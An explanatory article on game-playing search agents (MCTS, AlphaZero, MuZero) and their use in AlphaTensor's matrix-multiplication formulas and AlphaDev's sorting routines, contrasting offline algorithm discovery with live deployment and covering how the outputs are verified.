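# Game-derived search agents that produce algorithms and those that act in live systems

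## Game-playing search programs and two ways of using them

A search agent is a program that chooses its actions by looking ahead through possible futures, usually guided by a trained neural network. The best-known search agents play board games. In March 2016, AlphaGo, developed by the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol by four games to one. Specialists had thought play at that level was at least ten years away, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). AlphaGo's successors, AlphaZero and MuZero, started with less human knowledge of each game. DeepMind then applied the same methods to engineering problems, including how to multiply matrices (AlphaTensor), how to sort short lists (AlphaDev), and how strongly to compress each frame of a YouTube video.

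In some of these engineering projects, the agent searched in the laboratory and produced an algorithm that other programs now run without it. In others, engineers put a trained network into a live service, where it makes decisions continuously. The two uses differ in how likely engineers are to catch a mistake and how they can undo it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero and MuZero both rely on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead method that Rémi Coulom introduced for Go in 2006. The chess programs of the time examined nearly every line of play to some depth and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. This did not work well for Go because a typical position has about 200 possible moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good, quick scoring formula. MCTS instead samples lines of play and focuses mostly on the promising ones.

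The method grows a tree whose root is the current position and whose branches are moves. Plaat divides each iteration into four steps. *Select* follows the highest-scoring move at each position from the root to the edge of the tree. *Expand* adds one new position there. *Playout* continues the game from that position to its end, using random moves in the original version. *Backpropagate* updates every position on the path back to the root, adding one to its visit count and, if the playout ended in a win, one to its win count. A typical search runs between 1,000 and 10,000 iterations.

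The usual scoring rule for the first step, UCT, is

score = w/n + C · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of visits to the move, w the number of wins that followed, N the number of visits to the position above it, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried. Suppose there are two moves, a and b, and the search has tried each once, with a win for a and a loss for b. With C = 1, a scores 1.83 and b scores 0.83, so the third iteration goes to a. If a keeps winning, its bonus shrinks while b's slowly grows, and on the eleventh iteration b gets a second look. When time runs out the program plays the move with the most visits. It could pick the one with the best win rate, but a high win rate may rest on a handful of lucky playouts.

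### AlphaZero: a network that imitates its own search

AlphaZero judges positions with a neural network instead of random playouts, which are a crude way to do it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a single number v, a forecast of the final result. The network thus serves as both a policy network, which produces p, and a value network, which produces v.

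Both outputs feed the search. The value v takes the place of the playout. The probabilities enter the selection rule, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write out in full for MuZero, with the same constants as AlphaZero in board games. For searches of the usual length it comes very close to

score = Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n)

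Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the network's probability for it, and N and n are visit counts as before. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with forty times the bonus of a move at 0.01, so the search rarely explores moves with very low probabilities.

Training starts from random weights and uses no human games. AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations (its word for iterations) before each move. It records the share of visits that each move received, π, and at the end the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce

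(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that discourages large weights. The first part shrinks as the forecast v comes closer to the actual result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the search's visit shares π. This second part is what drives the improvement. A search that looks ahead usually picks better moves than the network does at a glance, so by copying the search the network improves, and the next search starts from a better guess.

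For chess, Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate 44 million games. The finished program played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess engine, and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero learns to play well on its own, but it starts with the rules of the game. Its search uses them to compute the position that follows each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Many practical systems have no equivalent set of rules. In video encoding, for instance, a planner has no simple equation for predicting how compressing one frame harder will affect the frames after it.

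Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero to plan with a learned model, which has three connected parts. A representation function turns what the program observes (a board, or recent images from a video game) into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function produces move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The tree search runs over hidden states, without using the real game until it has chosen an action.

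In training, the model predicts five steps ahead along a recorded sequence of play, and the training program corrects only its predictions of the policy, the value and the reward. The model does not have to reproduce the board or the screen, so it can leave out a great deal of irrelevant detail. However, its hidden states need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, so an engineer cannot count on being able to read the program's plan as a series of expected scenes.

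MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record on a standard suite of 57 Atari games. "Without the rules" is a slight simplification, because MuZero is still given the legal moves in the current position, though not in imagined later ones. It also needs an enormous amount of real play to learn from, 20 billion frames in the main Atari experiment.

One of the Atari tests bears directly on practical use. The researchers cut the search down to a single simulation, which amounts to letting the policy network choose alone, and MuZero still played well. They suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed much of the benefit of searching. A live service that cannot wait for a search can therefore keep the network and drop the search, with some loss of strength that depends on the task. (In Go, longer searches helped far more than they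 did in Atari.)

### Turning an engineering task into a game

To apply such a program to an engineering problem, someone has to describe the problem as a single-player game by defining the state, the moves, the score and when the game ends.

Rewriting a formula so that a computer can evaluate it with fewer operations can be treated as a game. The expression xy + xz + xw needs three multiplications and two additions, or five operations. Factoring out a common variable reduces the count, but the order matters. Factoring out x first gives x(y + z + w), which needs three operations. Factoring out y first and then x gives yx + x(z + w), which needs four. The state of the game is the list of variables factored out so far, and a move is the choice of the next one. The game ends when no variables remain, and the score is the operation count, where lower is better.

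With four variables, all 24 orders can be tried by hand. Search becomes useful for real formulas in physics or algebra software, which can be much larger. Plaat describes experiments on a large polynomial using plain MCTS, with no neural network. At 3,000 iterations per search, the best results needed about 4,000 operations, and the search found them when the exploration constant C was between 0.7 and 1.2. With smaller values, the search got stuck on mediocre orderings. With larger ones, many runs spread their iterations too widely and missed the best orderings.

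The choice of score deserves as much care as the search. Winning is the whole goal in chess, but an operation count is only a proxy for the fast and accurate calculation an engineer wants. The two forms of the formula are algebraically equal, but a computer that rounds intermediate results may give answers that differ in the last digits, and the operation count doesn't measure that difference. Whoever checks the result has to look for anything the score leaves out.

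### Two kinds of deployment

The two ways of using a search agent differ in what leaves the training system, who or what checks it, and whether the learned network is still making decisions when users are affected.

In an *artifact-producing deployment*, the agent searches offline and produces a fixed object, such as an algorithm or the shortened formula above. People and test programs can examine that object for as long as they like before anyone relies on it, and the same object later runs without the network. AlphaDev is an example. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that its sorting routines went into the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used compiler project. A program that sorts a list with these routines today runs ordinary processor instructions.

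In an *online-acting deployment*, the trained agent, or a network distilled from it, runs inside the live system. Engineers can test its performance before deciding whether to launch it. After launch, it makes the decisions that matter on untested inputs, and each decision usually takes effect before anyone has checked it. The main example is the controller in DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022). On a portion of YouTube's live traffic, it replaced the default rate control, the part of a video encoder that decides how many bits each frame may use.

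A network that acts in a live system doesn't have to keep learning. A frozen network keeps the weights it had at launch, so its decisions change only when its inputs do, and an engineer can reproduce a bad decision by feeding in the same input again. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) tested a frozen controller in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*. They trained it with 200 simulations per search, then tested the final network without search, using the compression setting it rated most probable.

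A network that keeps learning in production is harder to verify. Its weights change with the live data, so a test it passed last week may not hold for the current network. To undo the damage from a period of bad data, engineers need a saved copy of the earlier weights, and they also have to work out when the problem began.

### Gates, rollouts and rollback

Software companies have standard ways of limiting the harm from a faulty change, and both kinds of deployment can use them.

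A *review gate* is a point at which a person or a required check must approve something before it takes effect. *Release Engineering*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, lists approving source code and deploying a new release among the operations that need such approval. A gate can also be automatic. In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, a newly trained player replaced the current best only if it won by a margin of 55 per cent. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero dropped this test and updated its network continually.

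A *staged rollout* releases a change to a small share of users or traffic first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version that fails 20 per cent of its requests but receives 5 per cent of the traffic causes 1 per cent of the service's requests to fail.

*Rollback* returns a system to its earlier version after someone finds a fault. It is quick only where the operator controls the running copies. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, Google can repair Gmail within hours or days by sending new code to browsers, but it had no such option for software on mobile phones when it was preparing to launch Android.

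### Between the two ends

Some arrangements fall between these two deployments, because reviewed code may also make live decisions. The default rate control that the MuZero controller replaced was conventional software, and it too chose a compression setting for every frame of videos its programmers had never seen. A search agent could in principle write a rule for choosing these settings. Engineers would then read, test and approve the rule, which would run without the network. The rule would still be applied to cases the reviewers had not considered, but if it handled one badly, they could trace the choice to a particular line and change it, which is seldom possible with a network's weights.

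In another arrangement, a network can run inside a live system and propose decisions, with a person approving each one before it takes effect. This suits a system that makes a few important choices a day, but it would be useless for video, where a five-second clip at thirty frames a second requires 150 decisions.

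## AlphaTensor and algorithms that can be checked by algebra

Multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, is one of the most common operations in computing. Neural networks, computer graphics and weather simulations all depend on it, so a method that needs fewer steps could save a lot of work. In October 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a version of AlphaZero that searches for such methods. Each result is a fixed list of formulas that anyone can check with school algebra.

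### Strassen's seven multiplications

Take two 2×2 matrices, A and B, with entries a11, a12, a21, a22 and b11, b12, b21, b22, where the first digit gives the row and the second the column. The schoolbook rule for the top-left entry of the product is

c11 = a11·b11 + a12·b21

The other three entries also take two multiplications each, which makes eight in all. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to manage with seven. In the notation of Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, with p for each product, they are

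p1 = a11·(b12 − b22)
p2 = (a11 + a12)·b22
p3 = (a21 + a22)·b11
p4 = (a12 − a22)·(b21 + b22)
p5 = (a11 + a22)·(b11 + b22)
p6 = a22·(b21 − b11)
p7 = (a21 − a11)·(b11 + b12)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the answer:

c11 = p5 + p4 − p2 + p6
c12 = p2 + p1
c21 = p6 + p3
c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 − p3

To check c11, multiply out the brackets:

p5 = a11·b11 + a11·b22 + a22·b11 + a22·b22
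p4 = a12·b21 + a12·b22 − a22·b21 − a22·b22
−p2 = −a11·b22 − a12·b22
p6 = a22·b21 − a22·b11

Ten of the twelve terms cancel in pairs, leaving a11·b11 + a12·b21, which is the schoolbook rule. The other three entries work out the same way.

Strassen's method uses 18 additions and subtractions where the schoolbook method uses 4, so it is a poor way to multiply two small matrices of numbers. It is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains, a matrix with 20,000 rows and columns is also a 2×2 arrangement of blocks with 10,000 rows and columns each. Doubling the width of a block multiplies the work of schoolbook multiplication by eight but the work of addition by only four, so for large blocks one saved multiplication outweighs many extra additions. Applying the method again inside each block reduces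 the number of operations for n×n matrices from roughly n³ to n^2.81.

This only works if the formulas never swap a factor from A with a factor from B, because order matters when multiplying blocks. An older method by Shmuel Winograd uses 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices, but it assumes that xy equals yx, so it cannot work on blocks.

### From a matrix product to a tensor

In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) represent matrix multiplication as a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices A and B with product C, the array is 4×4×4. One axis lists the entries of A, another those of B, and the third those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in the sum that gives its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain 1, one for each multiplication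 in the schoolbook method.

A *rank-one term* is a cube built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w, by the rule that cell (i, j, k) contains u(i)·v(j)·w(k). Each such term corresponds to one multiplication in an algorithm. Strassen's p1, for example, multiplies a11 by b12 − b22 and goes into c12 and c22. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are

u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1), w = (0, 1, 0, 1)

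The list u gives the mixture of A entries, v the mixture of B entries, and w the outputs that receive the result.

Suppose that R of these terms add up to the tensor T. The definition of T and then the sum of terms give

c(k) = Σ T(i,j,k)·a(i)·b(j) = Σ w(k)·[Σ u(i)·a(i)]·[Σ v(j)·b(j)]

where the outer sum on the right runs over the R terms, each with its own u, v and w. Every term needs one multiplication, between the two square brackets. The numbers in u, v and w are constants, usually 1, 0 or −1, and multiplying by them is cheap. A sum of R rank-one terms is therefore an algorithm with R multiplications, and finding a faster algorithm means finding a shorter sum. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest possible sum the *rank* of the tensor. Nobody knows the rank even for 3×3 matrices.

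### TensorGame

AlphaTensor looks for short sums by playing a single-player game called TensorGame. The starting position is the tensor T. On each move the player chooses three lists, u, v and w, and the game subtracts the resulting rank-one term from the current position. The player wins when every cell is 0, because the subtracted terms must then add up to T. The player loses one point per move. A player who reaches the move limit also loses points equal to an upper estimate of the number of terms still needed.

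There are far more possible moves than in Go. In the 4×4 case, a move consists of three lists of 16 numbers, and each number can take five values (−2 to 2), so there are about 3.6 × 10³³ moves. AlphaTensor cannot give every move a probability as AlphaZero does, so its policy network samples some moves and the tree search considers only those.

Good training examples were also scarce. Breaking a tensor into few terms is very hard, but adding terms to make a tensor is easy, so the researchers generated 5 million sets of random terms and added up each set to get a tensor with a known solution. The network trained on these examples and on its own games. Training took about a week, with 1,600 processes playing games in parallel.

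AlphaZero values a position by its expected result. AlphaTensor instead averages roughly the best quarter of the results it forecasts, so it favours risky sequences of moves that might produce a record. This makes sense offline, where a failed game wastes only computing time and the researchers keep the best result out of many thousands. A controller in a live service cannot discard its failures this way.

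### Checking a result without the agent

To verify an algorithm, a person or a short program adds up its rank-one terms and compares the total with T, cell by cell. The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 16×16×16 = 4,096 cells, so checking a 47-term algorithm means adding fewer than 200,000 small whole numbers, which takes a laptop a moment. If every cell matches, the formulas are correct for every possible pair of matrices in that number system. Testing the formulas on a million random matrices would give weaker evidence, because the formulas might still fail on matrices that weren't tested.

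The check uses nothing from the neural network or the search. In Communications of the ACM's *Better Algorithms through Faster Math*, the mathematician Tammy Kolda calls AlphaTensor "a messy way to get to an algorithm that you can't actually verify". Her complaint is fair about the search, since nobody can follow why the network ranked one move above another, but the output can be verified. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* describes how an open problem of this kind can work. Anyone may submit a list of coefficients, from any source, and a program checks it exactly. Submissions must use exact fractions such as 1/2, because a decimal approximation could hide a small mismatch.

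A cell-by-cell check verifies a method for only one size of matrix. Splitting larger matrices into blocks extends the result to them, but some related problems have no such shortcut. For example, AlphaTensor found good methods for multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix (one whose entries change sign when reflected across the diagonal) for a few small sizes. To generalize these methods, the researchers had to understand them. They noticed a pattern, wrote down a rule for any size n, and proved that it always works. The rule needs (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications, about half as many as the best earlier method for large n.

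### Records on paper

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method and then found methods for several matrix sizes that use fewer multiplications than the best previously known. The table shows the number of multiplications. "Modulo 2" means arithmetic with only 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 0.

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Schoolbook | Best before | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 |
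| 4×4 by 4×4 | ordinary | 64 | 49 | 49 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | modulo 2 | 125 | 98 | 96 |

The earlier figure of 49, which had stood since 1969, comes from using Strassen's method twice, once on blocks and once inside them (7 × 7).

Three days after the AlphaTensor paper appeared, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz used a more conventional search to find a 5×5 method with 95 multiplications, one fewer than AlphaTensor's. According to Quanta Magazine, their program, which makes small changes to an existing algorithm, needed only a few seconds to make this improvement. It also found a different 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices after a week of computing from scratch. They had not tried that size before because they thought 49 was unbeatable, so AlphaTensor's contribution there was partly to show that a better method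 existed. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F_2* (2026) lists further 5×5 records from the same family of searches.

### Which numbers the formulas work for

The 47-multiplication method is correct only modulo 2. An unwanted term such as 2·a11·b22 counts as zero modulo 2, so the check passes, but the answer would be wrong with ordinary numbers. Because +1 and −1 are the same modulo 2, Fawzi and colleagues tried to repair the method by choosing a plus or minus sign for every 1, but a logic solver proved that no choice works. The same was true of their 96-multiplication method for 5×5 matrices. Such failures are common enough that *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) describes a search restricted from the start to the coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

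For ordinary numbers, the 4×4 count stayed at 49 until May 2025, when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a method with 48 multiplications. It used complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1 and take more work to multiply. Within weeks, Dumas and colleagues had rewritten it with ordinary fractions, using a change of coordinates that alters the coefficients but keeps the number of multiplications. The new version works in any number system that allows division by 2. This rules out arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 is zero, so neither the 47- nor the 48-multiplication method can replace the other.

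Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, showed that AlphaEvolve's method can be rewritten so that all its fractions have powers of two as denominators, but that no change of coordinates removes the fractions altogether. They also showed that another 48-multiplication method, which Igor Kaporin had announced earlier, has no equivalent in real numbers. As of autumn 2026, 48 multiplications was still the record for ordinary and complex numbers, and Epoch AI lists finding a 47-multiplication method as an unsolved problem.

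### Rounding error

The algebraic check assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer that rounds its intermediate results, terms that cancel on paper may not cancel in practice.

Strassen's formula for c11 shows the problem. Let a11 = b11 = 1, a22 = b22 = 100,000, and every other entry be 0. The correct value of c11 is 1, which the schoolbook rule gives. In Strassen's method, the product p5 is 100,001 × 100,001 = 10,000,200,001, which a machine that keeps eight digits rounds to 10,000,200,000. The formula then adds −10,000,000,000, −100,000 and −100,000. The result is 0 because rounding p5 removed the final 1, even though the formula is algebraically exact.

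Some correct algorithms suffer from this much more than others. In *Improving the numerical stability of fast matrix multiplication*, Ballard, Benson and colleagues (2015) compared methods for multiplying 4×2 by 2×3 matrices on 100 random pairs. Errors grew with each further division into smaller blocks, and a method with worse stability figures was noticeably less accurate than others that used just as many multiplications. One of those figures is the stability factor E, which is used to calculate a bound on the error, so lower is better. Strassen's method applied twice has E = 144, while Fawzi and colleagues report values from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's own 49-multiplication methods. All of AlphaTensor's methods pass the algebraic check. The reward counted multiplications, so it did not steer the agent towards the more accurate methods.

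Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, searched through equivalent forms of the 48-multiplication method for one that magnifies rounding errors less. Their error bound grows with matrix size as n^2.335, compared with n^2.628 for the earlier fractional version and n^2.772 for Strassen's method. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods they compared. It needs 284 additions and other simple operations, up from 230. These bounds use the square root of the sum of the squared entries to measure the size of the inputs. If the bounds use the largest single entry instead, Strassen's method is still slightly ahead, at n^3.585 against n^3.605.

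### Additions, memory and real speed

TensorGame's standard score also ignores additions. A reader of the mathematics blog cp4space calculated from DeepMind's published formulas that the 47-multiplication method takes 340 additions, according to a comment under the blog's *Matrix multiplication update*. Strassen's method applied twice takes 165. Reorganising the formulas can remove many additions without changing the multiplications. In *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive 4x4x4:48 algorithms into practice*, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) cut the simpler operations, such as additions, in the 48-multiplication method to 204, from 315 in the first published fractional version.

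Whether that is few enough depends on how a program uses the method. If it keeps dividing blocks until it reaches single numbers, the 204-operation version needs less arithmetic than the comparable 49-multiplication version with the fewest operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows, judging by the main terms of the operation-count formulas. If it divides the matrix once and multiplies the blocks by the schoolbook method, the same kind of count gives a crossover near 100 rows. Neither figure includes the time spent moving data between memory and processor, which can exceed the time spent on arithmetic, so the only reliable way to find out which version is faster is to run the code.

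Fawzi and colleagues did so by changing the reward. After each correct solution, a server compiled the algorithm, timed it on a real chip, and gave the agent a higher score the faster it ran. The test multiplied two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each divided once into 16 blocks, on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and a Google TPU v2. The researchers compared the results with the standard routine on the same chip, using the median of 200 runs. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports speed gains of 8.5 per cent on the V100 and 10.3 per cent on the TPU. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), reports 10 to 20 per cent for large matrices in general.

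Much of this gain came from Strassen's method. Brown (2022), writing to the mailing list of the matrix library BLIS, read the published TPU chart as showing Strassen's method 7 to 9 per cent faster than the standard routine and AlphaTensor's a few per cent faster again. The timings left out the time needed to move the matrices on and off the chip, and to cut them into blocks and reassemble the result. The researchers argued that a program usually does many multiplications in a row, which spreads out the transfer time, and that specially written code could make the cutting and reassembly take almost no time. Even so, a user who ran the published code would not necessarily see the published gain.

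The speed also depended on the hardware. The winning algorithms used more additions than Strassen's, but arranged them so that the compiler could merge them with other steps. Algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on the other. In an early version of the test, the measured advantage of a single algorithm over Strassen's varied between 4 and 11.6 per cent, mainly because the graphics processor kept changing its clock speed. The researchers fixed this by timing the two methods alternately. Unlike the algebraic check, a speed test has to be repeated whenever the chip or the compiler changes.

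### Whether anyone uses the algorithms

No public record shows that a production library has adopted an AlphaTensor algorithm. DeepMind released the formulas and a script for timing the fast versions on a V100 GPU, but this was not maintained library code. In its 2022 announcement, DeepMind said only that the algorithms could make computing more efficient. Alhussein Fawzi, the lead author, told Communications of the ACM that the speed tests were not "the same as embedding these algorithms on real world systems".

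Libraries had practical reasons to hold back. In *Matrix multiply breakthrough, AlphaTensor (could also do for other algorithms)*, a discussion among users of the Julia programming language, one participant pointed out that none of the popular libraries used even Strassen's method. He thought a gain of up to 20 per cent was not worth the extra memory for intermediate results. Others disagreed, and one reported gains of 10 to 20 per cent from Strassen's method on matrices of 480 to 1,920 rows, using a single processor thread. The memory problem also looks solvable, since *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a graphics-processor design that needs no more main memory than the standard routine. A library could use AlphaTensor's formulas in the same way, but it would gain only a few per cent over Strassen's.

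Google DeepMind nevertheless implies wide use on its website. In *AlphaZero and MuZero*, it credits AlphaZero's successors with faster ways to sort, hash and multiply matrices, and says these algorithms are used "trillions of times a day". There is public evidence for sorting, because AlphaDev's routines are in the LLVM C++ library. The page names no library, product or date for matrix multiplication, and DeepMind has not published these details elsewhere. Google DeepMind (2025) later described an improvement to matrix hardware, but it was a change to a circuit design and came from AlphaEvolve. Google may use an AlphaTensor algorithm internally without having announced it, but the "trillions" figure covers all three kinds of algorithm, and sorting and hashing alone could account for it.

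## AlphaDev and the review of its sorting code for LLVM libc++

AlphaDev's sorting routines are now part of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, which has several million users according to Mankowitz and colleagues. C++ programs sort a list by calling the library's std::sort function, which splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces and passes a piece of three, four or five items to a short routine for exactly that length. These routines, sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5, may run thousands of times in sorting one long list, so a small saving in each adds up.

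DeepMind used AlphaDev to look for faster sorting code and offered the results to libc++ in January 2022. The library's developers reviewed the code in public for eleven weeks, so anyone can read what they questioned and what they accepted without checking.

### AssemblyGame

AlphaDev wrote assembly instructions directly, whereas most programmers write in a language such as C++ and let a compiler translate their code into assembly. Each instruction is one basic operation for a processor, such as copying a number from memory into a register (one of the processor's few built-in storage slots) or comparing the values in two registers.

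AlphaDev searched for sorting programs by playing a single-player game called AssemblyGame. The game starts with an empty program, and each move adds one instruction to the end. The state consists of the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on a set of test inputs. After each move, a checking routine compares the program's outputs with the correctly sorted ones and calculates a reward for correctness. To reward speed as well, the researchers either deducted points for each instruction or measured the program's latency, the time it takes to finish, on real processors. The game ends after a limited number of moves, and AlphaDev wins if its program is both correct and fast.

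The game is hard because one wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program. The researchers narrowed the search by banning illegal or useless moves, such as a second comparison in a row, which would overwrite the result of the first.

AlphaDev chooses its moves as AlphaZero does, by combining tree search with a neural network. One part of the network processes the program and another processes the registers and memory. The network predicts correctness and latency separately, so the researchers had to time fewer than 0.002 per cent of the programs AlphaDev generated. Such short programs are hard to time because other work on the same machine can slow them down. The researchers ran each one on 10,000 random inputs, repeated the measurement across several machines, and took the fifth percentile of the results. They assumed that interference only adds time, so a value near the fast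 end should be closest to the true latency. Training took at most two days.

### Shorter programs and faster programs

The human benchmarks for sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 were *sorting networks*. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which looks at two positions and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, a comparator takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register, one compares, and two are conditional moves, which copy a value only if the comparison came out a certain way. Sort 3 needs three comparators, plus three instructions to load the items from memory and three to store them again:

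3 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 18

The same sum gives 28 for sort 4, which has five comparators, and 46 for sort 5, which has nine.

AlphaDev also searched for variable sorts, which accept any number of items up to a maximum. The table shows the number of instructions in each program when the researchers rewarded shorter programs.

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 |
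| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 |
| Variable sort, up to 3 | 33 | 21 |
| Variable sort, up to 4 | 66 | 37 |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 115 | 63 |

For the fixed sorts, shorter programs are reliably faster. Mankowitz and colleagues measured correlations of at least 0.98 between length and latency for sorts of three to seven items. Length does not reliably predict latency for variable sorts because they contain *branches*, points where the processor jumps to a different part of the program depending on the data. The correlation was 0.65 for sorts of up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, where longer programs tended to be faster. The researchers therefore based the reward for variable sorts on measured latency, and AlphaDev's versions took 4 to 6 per cent less time than the human ones.

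The human version of the variable sort for up to four items checks how many items there are and then calls a separate network for that number. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three items whether there are three or four. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then inserts it, which takes less work than a full sort 4 because the other three are already in order.

### Comparison with a simpler search

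The researchers also tried a stochastic search, AlphaDev-S, to find out whether the neural network was necessary. It makes random changes to a program and mostly keeps those that reduce a combined score for errors and length. The researchers gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

When the stochastic search started from an empty program, it never found the shortest fixed sorts or any working variable sort. When it started from a correct sorting network, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs on sort 3, sort 4 and sort 5 with less computation, but AlphaDev still did better on the variable sorts. That last comparison was slightly uneven because the stochastic search was optimized for program length instead of speed, as timing every change would have made it too slow.

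Only the fixed-length sorts went into libc++. Good sorting networks for those lengths already existed, so a simpler program that started from them could have produced routines just as short.

### The swap move

AlphaDev saved its instruction in sort 3 with a trick that the researchers call the *swap move*. Call the three items A, B and C. The first comparator puts B and C in order, so from then on B ≤ C. The other two comparators have to produce

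first = min(A, B, C)
second = max(min(A, C), B)
third = max(A, C)

Since B is no larger than C, C cannot be smaller than both A and B, and min(A, B, C) is just min(A, B).

This saves an instruction in the last comparator, which compares min(A, C) with B. The comparator uses min(A, C) for both of its outputs, so the program normally has to copy it to a spare register first. With the swap move, the program uses A instead of min(A, C) for the first output. A is still in another register, so the copy is unnecessary. The output is the same because if min(A, C) is smaller than B, it must be A, since C is not smaller than B. Otherwise the first output is B.

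The current LLVM source code has the swap move in a function named \_\_partially_sorted_swap. An ordinary comparator, \_\_cond_swap, runs before it. Given the list (3, 1, 2), sort 3 works as follows:

1. \_\_cond_swap compares the second and third items, 1 and 2. They are in order, so the list stays (3, 1, 2).
2. \_\_partially_sorted_swap compares the third item with the first. Since 2 is smaller than 3, it keeps 2 as a temporary value and writes 3 into third place.
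3. It compares the temporary value with the second item. Since 2 is not smaller than 1, it writes 1 into first place and 2 into second place.

The result is (1, 2, 3). The last step, which uses the swap move, fills first place with either the old first item or the second item.

The function is correct only if the items it receives are already partly in order. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), the programmer Justine Tunney turned DeepMind's published assembly fragment into a runnable program. When she gave it (3, 1, 2), it returned (2, 1, 3). She first thought this was a mistake, then realised that the fragment was only the last part of a sort. Her translation works if the second item is larger than the third, so it would have sorted (3, 2, 1) correctly.

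### Testing every ordering

A program like sort 3 only compares and moves numbers. It treats (3, 1, 2) exactly as it treats (900, −5, 40), because both have the largest number first and the smallest second. One example of each possible ordering is therefore enough to test it completely. Three numbers have 13 possible orderings: six if all are different, six if exactly two are equal, and one if all are equal. Four numbers have 75, and five have 541. AlphaDev's correctness check tested every ordering, so a program that passed was correct for every list of that length.

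(The argument assumes that comparisons are consistent. Floating-point numbers include a special "not a number" value that is neither smaller than, larger than nor equal to anything, and C++ makes no promise about sorting lists that contain it.)

The number of orderings to test grows quickly, from 75 for four items to 4,683 for six and 47,293 for seven. Sorting networks need fewer tests because of a classical theorem, the zero-one principle, which states that a network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list of numbers. For four items, there are only 16 such lists. The theorem does not cover AlphaDev's programs because it assumes that a program compares and swaps in one indivisible step, whereas these programs can compare in one instruction and move an unrelated value in the next. Mankowitz and colleagues found a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of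 zeros and ones but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). To test longer sorts quickly, they proved a new version of the theorem for programs that use only certain conditional moves. With it, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions on sort 6, two on sort 7 and one on sort 8.

AlphaDev's work on VarInt is a case where exhaustive testing isn't practical. VarInt is a way of storing whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for exchanging data. It splits a number into groups of seven binary digits, starting with the lowest, and puts an eighth digit in front of each group to show whether another group follows. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. To decode it, a program removes the first digit of each byte, reverses the order of the groups and reads 100101100, which is 300 in binary.

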